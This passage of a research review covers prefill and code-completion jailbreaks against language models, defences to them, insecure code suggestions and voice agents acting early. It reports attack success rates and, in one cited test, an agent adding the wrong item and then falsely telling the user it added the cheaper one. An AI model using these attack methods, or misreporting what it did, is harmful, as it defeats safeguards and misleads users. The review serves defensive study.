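Llama 3 8B was also the model that best resisted the altered requests, which had an average success rate of 0.5%. So a model can have several independent ways to refuse a request and still continue almost any harmful answer that someone starts for it. One possible reason, which Qi and colleagues gave for ordinary safety training, is that every refusal in the training data starts at the first token of the answer. This doesn't explain why the Gemma and Qwen models did so well, and Coalson and Hong accept that some models may need explicit training on prefills.

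### Training against many different openings

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, include prefills in training, although their main target is a different attack. Someone with a model's weights can estimate its refusal direction and edit the weights to delete it. INSEP makes harmful and harmless requests hard to tell apart along that direction, so the attacker's estimate finds little to delete. The training minimises

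$$\lambda_d\frac{d}{d_0}+\lambda_r\mathcal{R}+\lambda_c\mathcal{C}+\lambda_p\mathcal{P}.$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart the two kinds of request are, and $d_0$ is its value before training. $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ keep the original model's refusals of harmful requests and its answers to harmless ones. The prefill term is

$$\mathcal{P}=-\log\Pr(r\mid x,\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is an agreeable opening, drawn afresh at each step from a pool of 86. The pool includes formal and terse phrases, numbered steps, headings and the start of code blocks. This variety makes it harder for the model to learn a refusal that only works after one particular phrase.

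Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the average harm score under prefill fell from 0.339 to 0.036. The score runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a classifier, so it isn't an attack success rate.

Brugere and colleagues also retrained Qwen2.5-7B with parts of the method removed. The harm score under prefill was 0.101 with no defence, 0.022 with the full method and 0.062 without the prefill term. Without the separation term, which is INSEP's central idea, the score was 0.010. So on this model, the ordinary refusal training and the prefill term provide the protection against prefills.

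However, training on harmful prefixes doesn't guarantee protection. ART, another defence that uses this method, scored 0.302 on the same model, about three times as bad as with no defence. INSEP also doesn't stop someone from retraining the model to be harmful. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 without it.

### Assessing risk as the answer begins

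Fang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SafeThinker*, combine training with checks while the model runs. The full title promises "Reasoning about Risk", but the system doesn't write out any reasoning. A small classifier reads the model's activations and sorts each input:

- If the classifier is confident that the input is harmful, the system returns a fixed refusal.
- If it is confident that the input is harmless, a fine-tuned copy of the model answers. The copy has learned to recover from harmful openings through the recipe of Qi and colleagues.
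- If it is unsure, the original and the copy choose the next tokens together. Where their predictions differ sharply, the copy's first choice wins. Otherwise the system mixes the two sets of probabilities, with 80% of the weight on the copy. This joint step covers only the first two tokens.

The prefills came from harmful answers to the HEx-PHI instructions. These are the attack success rates for Llama 3 8B:

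| Length of prefill | No defence | Fine-tuned copy alone | Full SafeThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 81.5% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 20 tokens | 78.8% | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| 40 tokens | 68.5% | 0.6% | 4.5% |

The fine-tuned copy does better alone than as part of the system. The other parts help against some other attacks, but for prefills this result mainly supports the older fine-tuning recipe. The full system was less effective on Qwen2.5-14B, where it cut the rate from about 32% to between 11.5% and 13.6%.

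The classifier is a weak point because prefills often made harmful inputs look harmless or uncertain. The requests were openly harmful, so the classifier's input presumably included the prefill as well. Checking the request before the prefill, as Kwon's probe did, would avoid this problem.

### How demanding were the tests?

| Defence | Prefills in the test | Prefills in training | Test of needless refusals |
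|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | 5 to 25 tokens of an agreeing sentence | None | Yes |
| INSEP | Short agreeable phrases and titles | 86 other agreeable openings | Yes |
| SafeThinker | 10, 20 or 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 1 to 100 tokens of harmful answers | No |

Fail-closed alignment had the fairest test of whether a defence carries over to prefills, and the most uneven result. INSEP's test openings were new to the model but similar to those in training. SafeThinker's test used harmful content, which is more demanding than an agreeable phrase, but every prefill length was within the copy's training range.

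None of the three prefill tests used a prefill longer than 40 tokens or one written by the defended model. A prefill from another source may differ in style from the model's own writing, and it is unclear whether that makes recovery easier. The variety of prefills also matters, and *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) uses 23 per harmful request. It subtracts the model's compliance rate without a prefill from its rate with one to isolate the prefill's effect.

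Needless refusals are the main drawback of these defences. Coalson and Hong report that their models answered 88.5% of harmless requests, but this figure averages results from an easy set and XSTest, whose harmless requests sound dangerous. On XSTest alone, needless refusals rose from about 8% to 20% of requests on average, and from 0% to 24% for Gemma2-9B. The test had only 50 requests, and the training data included 200 others from the same benchmark, so the increase on unfamiliar requests could be larger.

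INSEP usually caused a smaller increase in needless refusals. On Qwen2.5-7B, they rose from 5.1% to 6.4%. Phi-4 had the highest rate with INSEP, at 21.7%, while no undefended model exceeded 10.3%. A rival method, latent adversarial training, had an even lower average harm score under prefill, at 0.003. But it made Llama-3.2-1B refuse about 87% of harmless requests, so its low harm score on that model is weak evidence that the model recognises a harmful answer.

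SafeThinker's evaluation has no comparable test. Llama 3 8B's scores fell little on general conversation and school mathematics, and fell from 97.0% to 92.9% on database queries. Those tasks seldom resemble harmful requests, so the results don't show whether the system refuses too many borderline requests.

All three evaluations used models with at most 14 billion parameters, and Coalson and Hong tested none that reason before they answer. In models that do reason first, the bad opening can be in the reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) describes a reinforcement learning method that starts a model with flawed reasoning and rewards it for recovering and giving a safe and helpful answer.

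### Why one prefix length doesn't settle another

Each prefix length poses a different prediction problem. Training that makes a refusal likely after 40 tokens changes $\Pr(r\mid x,h_{\le 40})$, but this doesn't mathematically guarantee a change in $\Pr(r\mid x,h_{\le 500})$. Researchers have to measure whether the behaviour carries over.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) tested prefills of up to 2,500 tokens. The harmful text came from a GPT model fine-tuned to comply, whose answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. Models trained with Qi and colleagues' recipe often refused after short prefills but steadily less often after longer ones. After 500-token prefills, the trained version of Gemma-2-9B refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set. The undefended version refused at most 1.3%, so the training still helped well beyond the 100 tokens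 it covered.

These figures depend on a crude measure. Zhang and colleagues looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, which misses later refusals and counts early ones even if the model then complies. Models do sometimes comply after starting to refuse. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) studied a coding model after harmful fine-tuning and found that, of 68 requests where it initially leaned fairly strongly towards refusal, 52 still led to harmful content.

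The decline with length may occur partly because the model's tendency to refuse fades as the prefill goes on. Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked signals for harm and refusal inside open models at each token of a prefill. Both signals weakened, but only the refusal signal fell to the level typical of harmless requests by the end. A test with a short prefill can end before the refusal signal has faded.

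Longer prefills aren't always more effective. Without a defence, Llama 3 8B became less likely to give a harmful answer as the prefill grew from 10 to 40 tokens, while the Llama 2 model that Qi and colleagues tested became more likely to give one. A longer harmful passage gives the model more evidence that something is wrong, but also more harmful text to continue. Which effect is stronger may depend on the model and the text.

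Zhang and colleagues found that models can often still use that evidence if something prompts them to. Every 100 tokens or so, their software makes a temporary copy of the conversation and adds the marker that normally opens the model's turn to the end of the copy. If the model starts to refuse there within 20 tokens, the software stops the real answer. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token prefill, but more than 95% of the time with this check, even after 500 tokens. The method needs no training, but a user reading a streamed answer could see nearly 100 tokens of harmful text before the next check stops it.

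## What goes wrong when a model completes a half-written query or program?

A completion system can suggest a harmful idea to someone who didn't ask for it. It can also write code that works but is easy to attack, or help finish a malicious program that the same model might refuse to write from a description. These failures are hard to prevent because the system has only a fragment of the input and must respond almost immediately.

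### How completing differs from answering

A chat request usually states what the person wants, but a completion system has to guess the rest from a few letters in a search box or a function with a gap in it. It offers the most likely continuation given past searches or the surrounding code, which may be a slur or a security flaw if enough people have typed one after similar text.

Refusal also fits poorly into a completion, because "I can't help with that" is an ordinary reply in a chat but almost never comes next in the middle of a program. Safety training has most of its effect on the opening of a response, and in a completion the user has already written that part. Instead of refusing, a completion system can simply show nothing. The user then has to type a little more and may not notice.

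A search box can complete a neighbour's name with "fraudster" even when the user hasn't asked about fraud. A user who gets an offensive answer from a chatbot, by contrast, has usually raised the subject.

### Suggestions built from other people's searches

Search engines have traditionally suggested the most popular past queries that begin with what the person has typed. Hiemstra (2020), in *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, tested this method on a public log from the AOL search engine. Each list of ten suggestions scored 1 if the query the person went on to submit came first, 1/2 if it came second, and so on down to 1/10, or 0 if it was missing. After one typed letter, the average score was only 0.026, so at least 74% of the lists did not include the person's query. People therefore see many suggestions for things they did not plan to look up.

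Some of these suggestions have led to lawsuits. In 2010, a French appeals court ordered Google to remove the word for "scam" from its suggestions for a distance-learning company. Google argued that its algorithm only reflected what users had searched for, but the court held Google responsible for the suggestions. Google lost a similar case in Italy over "con man" and "fraud". In Japan, a man who had been unable to find a job won a court order requiring Google to disable suggestions that linked his name to crimes he had nothing to do with. Bettina Wulff, a former first lady of Germany, sued over "escort" and "prostitute". Google has since filtered offensive completions for people's names.

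Suggestions can also spread misinformation. Hiemstra recounts that Google once suggested "Did the holocaust happen", and the top result for that query was a neo-Nazi site. Such problems get worse over time because people click shocking suggestions out of curiosity, and the search engine logs each click as a new search, which raises the suggestion's ranking. Some people also manipulate the logs, and one group of researchers found hundreds of thousands of manipulated terms in major search engines.

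Removing a suggestion seems to help a little. In the year after Google removed the suggestion "are Jews evil", people asked such questions about 10% less often than in the year before. If the removal caused the whole drop, roughly one in ten of the earlier searches came from the suggestion, and the rest came from people who would have asked anyway.

Hiemstra proposes taking suggestions from the text of links on web pages instead of from query logs. Link text predicted queries better than the logs after the user had typed two words (0.415 against 0.354) but worse after three letters (0.066 against 0.135). The test didn't measure whether the suggestions were less harmful, and people can manipulate links too.

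### What Google and Baidu suppress

Liu, Pinoli and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of online search engine autocompletion in Google and Baidu*, typed "why are [group] so" into both search engines for 146 social groups, using Chinese translations for Baidu. Google made no suggestions for any of the seven groups defined by sexual orientation, and made some for only 9 of 30 ethnic and regional groups. Baidu returned far fewer empty lists. Google changed the question or substituted another group in 53% of its suggestions, and Baidu did so in 41%.

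Among the suggestions that kept both the question and the group, more than half were negative in almost every category. For "Asian parents", for example, Google suggested "controlling" and "harsh". But the question invites complaints, and a language model labelled the suggestions, so "negative" also includes words like "lonely" and "poor" that aren't insults. Outsiders also can't easily tell whether an empty list comes from a filter or from a lack of searches. Baidu's empty lists were mostly for groups such as hipsters, who are less familiar in China. Still, the results suggest that blocking suggestions for some groups leaves many stereotypes about others in place.

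Language models can also write suggestions that nobody has searched for. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives examples from models asked to propose further searches. GPT-4o suggested "maintaining healthy weight" in response to a query about tall women that didn't mention weight, and GPT-4 Turbo interpreted "food for short men" as a possible wish to grow taller. These are selected examples from older models, so they don't show how common the problem is.

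### Why filters struggle with a few typed letters

A word filter works poorly on search queries because the same word can be safe or unsafe depending on the words around it. Mahabal, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Query Safety at Pinterest*, point out that "nude" is an unsafe query by itself but "nude lipstick" is about cosmetics. "Wake and bake" contains only harmless words but is about marijuana. Slang and misspellings add thousands more variants, and a prefix may end before the word that would make the meaning clear.

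Pinterest's system draws on what else people search for in the same session. If at least three other queries in a short session are about drugs, that is weak evidence that a given query is too, and the evidence adds up over many sessions. Starting from 20 drug-related queries, the system found 15,670 more with over 99% precision, and Pinterest used them to train a classifier. Unsafe suggestions on the site fell by 90%. But session evidence exists only for queries that people have already entered, so the classifier must label a new misspelling or newly generated suggestion from its text alone.

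Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Query Auto-Completion for Long and Short-Term Interests with Adaptive Detoxification Generation*, built a filter into the model that writes the suggestions. They developed it for Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. During training, the model proposes up to four completions for a prefix, and a separate classifier scores them. The model also has a special "reject" token, $r$. It learns to give each acceptable completion $y_+$ a higher probability than $r$, and each unacceptable one $y_-$ a lower probability. Their training formula simplifies to minimising

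$$-\sum_{y_+}\log\frac{P(y_+)}{P(y_+)+P(r)}-\sum_{y_-}\log\frac{P(r)}{P(r)+P(y_-)},$$

where every probability depends on the prefix and the user's past searches. In use, the system hides any completion that is less probable than the reject token. If that leaves nothing, the user sees no suggestions. Because the classifier is needed only in training, the system responds in 20 milliseconds, within its limit of 30.

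| Prefixes tested | Result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | At least one toxic suggestion | 19.31% | 6.55% |
| All | Suggestions include the user's actual query | 31.70% | 29.42% |
| Toxic only | At least one toxic suggestion | 50.53% | 18.02% |
| Toxic only | Suggestions include the user's actual query | 13.58% | 4.18% |

The toxicity figures include a penalty for showing fewer suggestions, so the system can't score well just by withholding suggestions. The drop from 13.58% to 4.18% is mostly intended, since the system shouldn't help complete a toxic query. But with the filter, nearly one in five toxic prefixes still led to a toxic suggestion.

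Wang and colleagues also define "toxic" broadly, counting spelling and grammar mistakes as well as sexual and politically sensitive content. When people checked 3,000 suggestions from the live product, the share of bad ones had fallen by 0.81 percentage points. Pornography and misinformation accounted for 0.25 points of that drop. Nearly all the rest came from fewer typos, repetitions and irrelevant suggestions, which are improvements in quality rather than safety.

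### Insecure suggestions for ordinary programmers

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) distinguishes two failures that tests of code completion measure. Vulnerability tests check whether an ordinary request produces code that an attacker could exploit. Refusal tests check whether the model declines to write malicious software. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Refusing ordinary requests doesn't solve the problem of vulnerable code, because a programmer who asks for a login page still needs one that is secure.

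The best-known vulnerability study, by Pearce and colleagues, tested GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as a programmer types. According to *GenSIaC* (2025), they gave it 89 unfinished programs and collected 1,689 completions, of which about 40% were vulnerable.

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part of the study with a newer version of Copilot. The researchers used 29 scenarios covering 12 types of weakness. The unfinished programs contained no vulnerabilities, and the researchers placed the cursor where the missing code belonged. They collected up to 55 suggestions per scenario, discarded duplicates and code with syntax errors, and checked the rest by hand or with CodeQL, a program that scans code for known flaws.

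| Type of weakness | Vulnerable suggestions, original study | Vulnerable suggestions, replication |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords written into the code | 13 of 66 (20%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Database commands open to tampering | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| Unsafe loading of data from strangers | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |
| All 12 types | 209 of 572 (36.54%) | 112 of 411 (27.25%) |

The first suggestion, which a programmer is most likely to use, was vulnerable in 11 of the 29 scenarios in the original study and in 5 in the replication. GitHub had meanwhile added a system to block common insecure patterns, including passwords in code, which probably explains some of the improvement. But the measurement also changed, because the replication used a newer version of CodeQL and a stricter rule for removing duplicates. In one scenario about storing passwords, most suggestions contained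 errors and counted as not vulnerable. The replication also didn't test whether the code worked, so a useless suggestion could count as secure.

### Newer tests that attack the code

More recent studies run the finished program, check that it works and then try to exploit it. In *SecRepoBench* (2025), Shen, Dilgren and colleagues removed code from 318 places in real C and C++ projects where developers had once fixed a vulnerability, then asked models to fill the gaps. The best standalone model was GPT-5. Its code passed the project's tests in 54.1% of tasks, and in 39.3% of tasks it both passed the tests and withstood the attack, so about 27% of its working completions were vulnerable.

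When GPT-5 ran inside OpenHands, an agent that can explore the whole project, 79.6% of its completions worked, and 51.3% of all completions were both working and secure. This is better overall, but the share of working code that was vulnerable rose to about 36%. The agent may have got code to work on harder tasks, which are also harder to do securely.

In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026) report much worse figures from November 2026. They tested six models, including GPT-5.4, on 145 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities in 51 projects. When the models saw only the current file, 56.9% of their completions worked but only 12.6% both worked and were secure, so about 78% of the working code was exploitable. Part of the reason is that the file often lacked the relevant security rule. In 99 tasks the rule was elsewhere in the project, and in 8 it couldn't be inferred from the project code.

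These results mainly show that code which passes its tests is often unsafe. They don't show that code completion has become less secure since 2023, because the tasks are different and the tests are stricter. They also don't estimate how often an ordinary suggestion is vulnerable, because every task is set at a point where a developer had already made a serious mistake. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) cites a similar result from another benchmark, BaxBench, where attacks succeeded on around half of the correct programs.

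Automated scanning, the older method, also looks less reliable now. When Yu and colleagues ran scanners on the same completions, the scanners missed 40% of the code that the team's attacks had exploited. They flagged 27% of the code that had resisted attack, although some of those warnings may have been right.

### Do models refuse less when asked to complete malicious code?

Older models often continue malicious code instead of refusing. *RMCBench* (Chen et al., 2024) tested 11 models on 473 malicious prompts. The models refused 40.36% of the requests that described a program in words, but only 11.52% of those that supplied malicious code to complete or translate. The comparison isn't perfect, because a person who supplies malicious code has already done part of the work.

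Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, compared completion tools with chat models. One type of attack succeeded 99.4% of the time on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q, another completion tool. Among the chat models, it succeeded 68.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, 23.8% on GPT-4 and 36.5% on GPT-4o. The attack worked less often on Amazon Q than on GPT-3.5, so a completion tool isn't always less safe than a chat model. Copilot's higher rate may also be partly due to its underlying model, a version of Codex, which is older than GPT-4.

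Cheng and colleagues suggest that speed is part of the problem, because a tool that must respond while someone types has little time for safety checks. Copilot also draws on the file name, the current file and other files in the project, so checking only the text near the cursor would miss much of the model's input.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. In *Breaking the Code*, Saha and colleagues (2025) started agents with an empty workspace, one incomplete malicious file, or a malicious project with a function missing. According to Young and Moody, the agents accepted 61% of requests in the empty workspace. The attacks succeeded about 71% of the time with one file and 75% with a project. An agent can accept a request and still fail to complete it, so the real difference in attack success is probably larger.

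Young and Moody also describe some evidence in the other direction. In RedCode, a 2024 benchmark, agents were more likely to reject risky instructions written as code than the same kind of instructions in ordinary language. One possible reason is that code can openly show a dangerous operation, whereas an unfinished program leaves the dangerous part for the model to write.

*CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, September 2026), the newest study on this question, had one model write unfinished code for a harmful request and revise it if the target model refused. Across eight models, the attack succeeded on 75.5% of requests on the first attempt and 96.25% within five. The best automated attack written in ordinary language averaged 37%.

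These figures come from an attack designed to succeed, so they are weak evidence about ordinary code completion. When Liang and colleagues replaced their full instructions with a short request to complete the code, the attack's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 90% to 40%. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the study shows that the weakness lasted into the generation of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, but not whether it persists in the leading models of late 2026.

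Completion attacks may also work differently inside the model from prefills. In Kwon's tests, prefills left the model's internal signal of harm in place. In Llama 3 8B, however, Liang and colleagues found that the successful code prompts produced internal states close to those for harmless code. If this holds for other models, checking the request before the model answers would protect less well against malicious code than against prefills.

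*Code as a Weapon* (2026) argues that coding models should refuse more strictly than chat assistants, because a single lapse can produce a working weapon rather than a description of one. The evidence suggests that many do the opposite. In an unpublished test of 13 coding models, Young and Moody found that the models refused to explain harmful techniques more often than they refused to write the matching programs, by 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

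### What an evaluation has to vary

A completion test that uses only one kind of fragment can give a badly misleading refusal rate. *Willing but Unable* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter coding model refused 5% of tasks based on short snippets but about three-quarters of those based on longer web applications. The two sets of tasks differ in more than length, so length may not be the only cause.

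The cursor's position determines what is left to write. In the Copilot replication, the cursor was always at a point where a careless line would create a vulnerability. If the programmer had already written the security check, the same tool would have had fewer chances to introduce one. A cursor can also split a word or token. *Mellum* (2025), a report on a completion model from the software company JetBrains, notes that cutting code at arbitrary characters reveals errors that are common in real editors. These are quality errors, and a safety test would have to check separately whether they also affect security or refusals.

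Yu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how surrounding files affect a model's code. In one task, the model must write code that reads the dimensions of a GIF image. A width of zero crashes the program, and the code for other image formats in the same project checks for this. GPT-5.4 wrote vulnerable code every time when given any of four sets of context that lacked such a check, and secure code every time when given a set that included one.

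They also changed one piece of context at a time across many tasks. Removing a relevant safeguard lowered the share of secure completions by 3.9 to 8.1 percentage points. Adding one insecure example raised the share of working but exploitable code by 6.3 points, even when the safeguard remained, while irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. Even with all the relevant security code in view, the models wrote secure completions only 24.8% of the time. Coding agents, which choose what to read, came across the relevant safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs.

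An evaluation should also record what users do with the suggestions. In search, a suggestion can affect users who don't select it, and people are more likely to notice the ones at the top. *Perception-Aware Bias Detection for Query Suggestions* (2026) therefore gives higher-ranked suggestions more weight when it measures bias. With the standard weighting, $1/\log_2(i+1)$ for position $i$, a biased suggestion in first place counts more than twice as much as one in fourth.

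A vulnerable suggestion does no damage if the programmer rejects or repairs it. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2024) had 25 people solve one problem with Copilot and another without it. Seventeen produced working solutions to both. They averaged practically the same score with Copilot (65.2) as without it (66.3), on a scale where 100 means none of the possible vulnerabilities were present.

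Other user studies had different results. *GenSIaC* describes one with 58 students in which those with an AI assistant introduced security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without one. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites another in which people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to think it was secure. Asare and colleagues told their participants to write secure code, and most of the participants had never used Copilot, so they may have checked its suggestions more carefully than regular users do.

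## What happens when a voice assistant acts before the speaker has finished?

The assistant usually answers sooner, often by a second or more, but it may act on words that the speaker is about to take back. This risk matters most when the action can't be reversed, as with a payment. Of five systems from 2026 that start work early, only one has a main test that counts such wrong actions.

### From sound to action

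A conventional voice assistant works in stages. A speech recogniser turns sound into text, a detector decides when the speaker has finished, a language model reads the text and calls any tools it needs, and a synthesiser speaks the answer. Running the stages one after another is slow. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen et al., 2026) tested an assistant built this way, and it took about 10 seconds on average to deliver its answer after the user stopped talking. Newer systems save time by reasoning and calling tools while they listen.

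A voice assistant that acts before the speaker has finished works from a partial transcript, which a streaming recogniser updates as sound arrives. Later sounds can change its transcription of earlier words. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that produces provisional text during speech, then reprocesses the whole utterance once the speaker stops. Huang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Confucius4-R2T2* that an agent acting on partial text can take a wrong action if a word is later revised.

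One remedy, called local agreement, releases only the words that two consecutive partial transcripts share. If the first reads "send 500 to Anna" and the next "send 500 to Hannah", it releases "send 500 to". Confucius4-R2T2 instead learns to wait until it has enough audio, and never changes text it has released. But a stable transcript protects only against the recogniser's mistakes. Even a perfect recogniser will transcribe both names if the speaker says "Anna" and then changes it to "Hannah".

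The detector has to distinguish a finished turn from a pause. Developers generally prefer a late reply to an interruption, and *Less can be More* (2026) scores detectors accordingly. It counts a detection more than 50 milliseconds before the true end of the turn as a false alarm, and a late one as correct but delayed. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026) found in *TurnBench* that when people take turns smoothly, the next speaker typically starts 151 milliseconds before the previous one finishes. None of the 14 systems they tested could match this timing without too many false alarms.

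Simple timers can still outperform trained detectors at recognising when a speaker has finished. In *Voice-Light*, Braun (2026) tested detectors on 1,673 silences from 11 real conversations. A policy based mainly on the length of the silence recognised 95.6% of finished turns before an 800-millisecond limit, compared with 12.5% for an early version of Braun's trained detector. Each wrongly cut off one of the 37 speakers who were only pausing, but that sample is too small for a reliable error rate.

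An assistant can act before or after the detector decides that speech has ended. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "commitment boundary" for the point where a provisional interpretation becomes a stored fact, a plan or a request that software can execute. A speculative tool call crosses that boundary while the person is still speaking, though a cautious assistant may wait for the speaker to finish and confirm the request.

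### How often do commercial assistants call tools early?

Lin and colleagues played 100 recordings of real people, with their hesitations and changes of mind, to five speech models and a conventional pipeline, all using simulated tools. The share of tool calls made before the user had finished ranged from 10.8% for GPT-Realtime to 41.6% for Grok. GPT-Realtime also did best when speakers corrected themselves, completing 58.8% of those tasks, compared with 29.4% for Grok.

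In one recording, the user asks about flights to Rome on June 1, then changes the request to Milan on June 3. Gemini Live 3.1 called its tool 2.27 seconds before the user finished and searched for flights to Rome. But an early call isn't always wrong. Another model, Ultravox, called its tool slightly before the user finished and got both the new city and the new date right.

Waiting for the user to finish doesn't guarantee success either. The conventional pipeline made its call 1.79 seconds after the user finished and still searched for Rome. Lin and colleagues think its recogniser had finalised the first version of the request before the correction arrived. That pipeline had the lowest success rate on self-corrections, at 17.6%. These results date from April 2026, and OpenAI has since released a newer voice model, so the rates may have changed.

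### One request, second by second

Suppose a user says "Send 500 to Anna", hesitates for about two seconds, and continues "no, to Hannah, and make it 50". The recogniser updates its transcript once a second.

| Time | Newest words in the transcript | What the assistant can reasonably do | Can it undo this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | "Send 500" | Check the balance | Yes, it can ignore the result |
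| 2 to 4 s | "to Anna" | Look up Anna and draft a transfer | Yes, it can delete the draft |
| 5 s | "no" | Set the draft aside and keep listening | Yes |
| 6 s | "to Hannah" | Look up Hannah and change the draft | Yes |
| 7 s | "and make it 50" | Change the amount in the draft | Yes |
| After the end | Nothing new | Read back the transfer, then send it if the user agrees | Perhaps not, once it is sent |

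The transcript twice forms a complete command that the user doesn't want. At 2 seconds the command is to send 500 to Anna, and at 6 seconds it is to send 500 to Hannah. An assistant that assumes the first correction is the last would send Hannah ten times the intended amount. The names also sound alike, so the read-back should include a distinguishing detail, such as a surname.

Speaking early is riskier than looking something up, because the assistant can't take back words like "I'm sending 500 to Anna" once the user has heard them. Huang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SayWhen*, therefore look for a reply that fits every likely continuation of the request. Someone who begins "Could you check order W1234567 and tell me whether" may want to track, return or exchange the order. All of these require finding the order, so the assistant can look it up and say "I'll pull up the order". It never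 makes or announces a change before the user finishes. Any sign of a correction before the early reply starts blocks that reply for the rest of the turn.

In a test on 72 unfinished requests, a voice assistant that followed the single most likely continuation gave a useful early reply that didn't conflict with the rest of the request in 8.2% of cases. In some other cases, its reply did conflict with what the user went on to say. When all four predicted continuations had to support the reply, the share of useful early replies fell to 6.0% and there were no conflicts.

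Another test used a simulated shop with 30 tasks and fixed rules to choose the early reply. The reply began an average of 1.1 seconds before the user finished, counting tasks with no early reply as zero. The assistant completed 16 tasks, the same number as when it waited. A version that spoke at once, without checking for later corrections, completed 18 and had no conflicts, so this small test doesn't show that the check helps.

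### Keeping early work private

The simplest safeguard is to prepare a reply but withhold it until the final transcript confirms the request. Braun's Voice-Light starts preparing a reply after 80 to 160 milliseconds of apparent silence. It keeps the reply if the final transcript differs from the earlier one only in capitals, punctuation, spacing or apostrophes, and discards it if a word has changed. In the example, Voice-Light might prepare a reply about Anna during the pause but would discard it when "no" arrived.

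Jung, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Tool Latency in On-Device Cascaded Voice Agent Through Speculative Execution*, apply the same idea to web searches on a phone. The software uses simple rules to find likely searches in the partial transcript and starts them while the user is talking. It then checks the results against the final transcript and gives the suitable ones to the language model before the model writes its answer. The phone never changes an alarm or a calendar entry before the user has finished speaking.

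### Holding back sensitive calls

An assistant that can change things needs a rule for which tools may run early. Hooper, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Interaction Agents*, sort tools by hand into those that only read information and those that change something. Reading tools run at once. The model can plan a call to a changing tool early, but the software holds it until two conditions are met:

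- The user's final words have arrived.
- The model has either moved on to a new call or paused, which signals that it has finished editing the earlier ones.

Until then, the model can rewrite a call by reusing its number, or cancel it. Cancelling a call also cancels any others that depend on its result. In the example, the lookup of Anna runs immediately and the transfer waits. When "to Hannah" arrives, the model replaces the lookup and edits the transfer before any money moves.

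This rule still depends on the end-of-turn detector. If the detector wrongly classifies the pause after "Anna" as the end of the turn, the software will release the transfer two seconds before the correction. A separate confirmation protects against that error. In the SayWhen simulation, changes to orders required the user's approval.

*Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes what can happen without such a rule. Its system starts a new round of reasoning every half second while the user speaks, and a second model later writes the answer from whatever results are ready. The general instructions for the first model don't distinguish between tools that read information and tools that change something. In one test, the system put a $99.99 coffee maker in the cart before the user had finished stating a $50 budget. It then found one for $40 but didn't update the cart. It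 told the user that it had added the cheaper one, while quoting the old total of $99.99.

### Cancelling before the deadline

Some services let a caller cancel an action for a short time after it starts. Hu and Wang (2026), in *RASSG*, use this window to start actions early and withdraw them if the speaker seems likely to change the request. Their controller starts an action once three consecutive transcripts give the same details. It then works out when the action becomes irreversible:

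$$b=\min\{c+w,\ \max(c,\,s+\ell)\}.$$

Here $c$ is the time the current version of the request started, $w$ is the length of the cancellation window, $s$ is the time the work first began, and $\ell$ is how long the work takes. The action becomes irreversible when the window closes or the work finishes, whichever comes first.

In the example, the transcripts at 2, 3 and 4 seconds all give 500 and Anna, so the transfer starts at 4 seconds. Suppose the transfer takes 4 seconds and the sender can cancel during the first 3, which makes the deadline 7 seconds. "Hannah" appears at 6 seconds, in time to change the recipient. If the earlier work is still useful, the new deadline is 8 seconds. "Make it 50" arrives at 7, so the assistant correctly sends 50 to Hannah.

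With a window of only 1.5 seconds, the deadline would come at 5.5 seconds. The transcript would then contain "no" but no new name, so the controller could only cancel the transfer or let it proceed, not redirect it.

### Is it worth cancelling?

Hu and Wang train a small predictor to estimate the probability $p$ that the current details are wrong or that the speaker will replace them. It uses signals such as the words so far, the pauses and the recogniser's confidence. At the last moment when cancellation is still possible, the controller cancels if

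$$C_{\text{stale}}\,p > C_{\text{cancel}}+\beta g(1-p).$$

The left side is the expected loss from letting a wrong action go through. The right side contains the loss from cancelling itself and the expected loss from throwing away $g$ seconds of useful work, at $\beta$ per second.

Suppose a wrong payment is a loss of 100, cancelling is a loss of 1, and cancelling a correct payment also wastes a second of work, a further loss of 1. If $p$ is the probability that the payment is wrong, the controller should cancel when $100p>1+(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above about 2%. If the action is a search, and a wrong search is a loss of only 2, it should cancel only when $p$ is above about 67%. A hesitant "no" would probably be enough to stop the payment but might not stop the search.

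The weakness of this design is that it considers the harm of a wrong action only when deciding whether to cancel. The controller starts a payment after three matching transcripts, just as it would a search. If a 2% risk is enough to justify cancelling a payment, it makes more sense to wait until the user has finished before starting it. The method suits actions that are slow to complete, easy to cancel and only moderately harmful if wrong.

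### What did the five systems gain?

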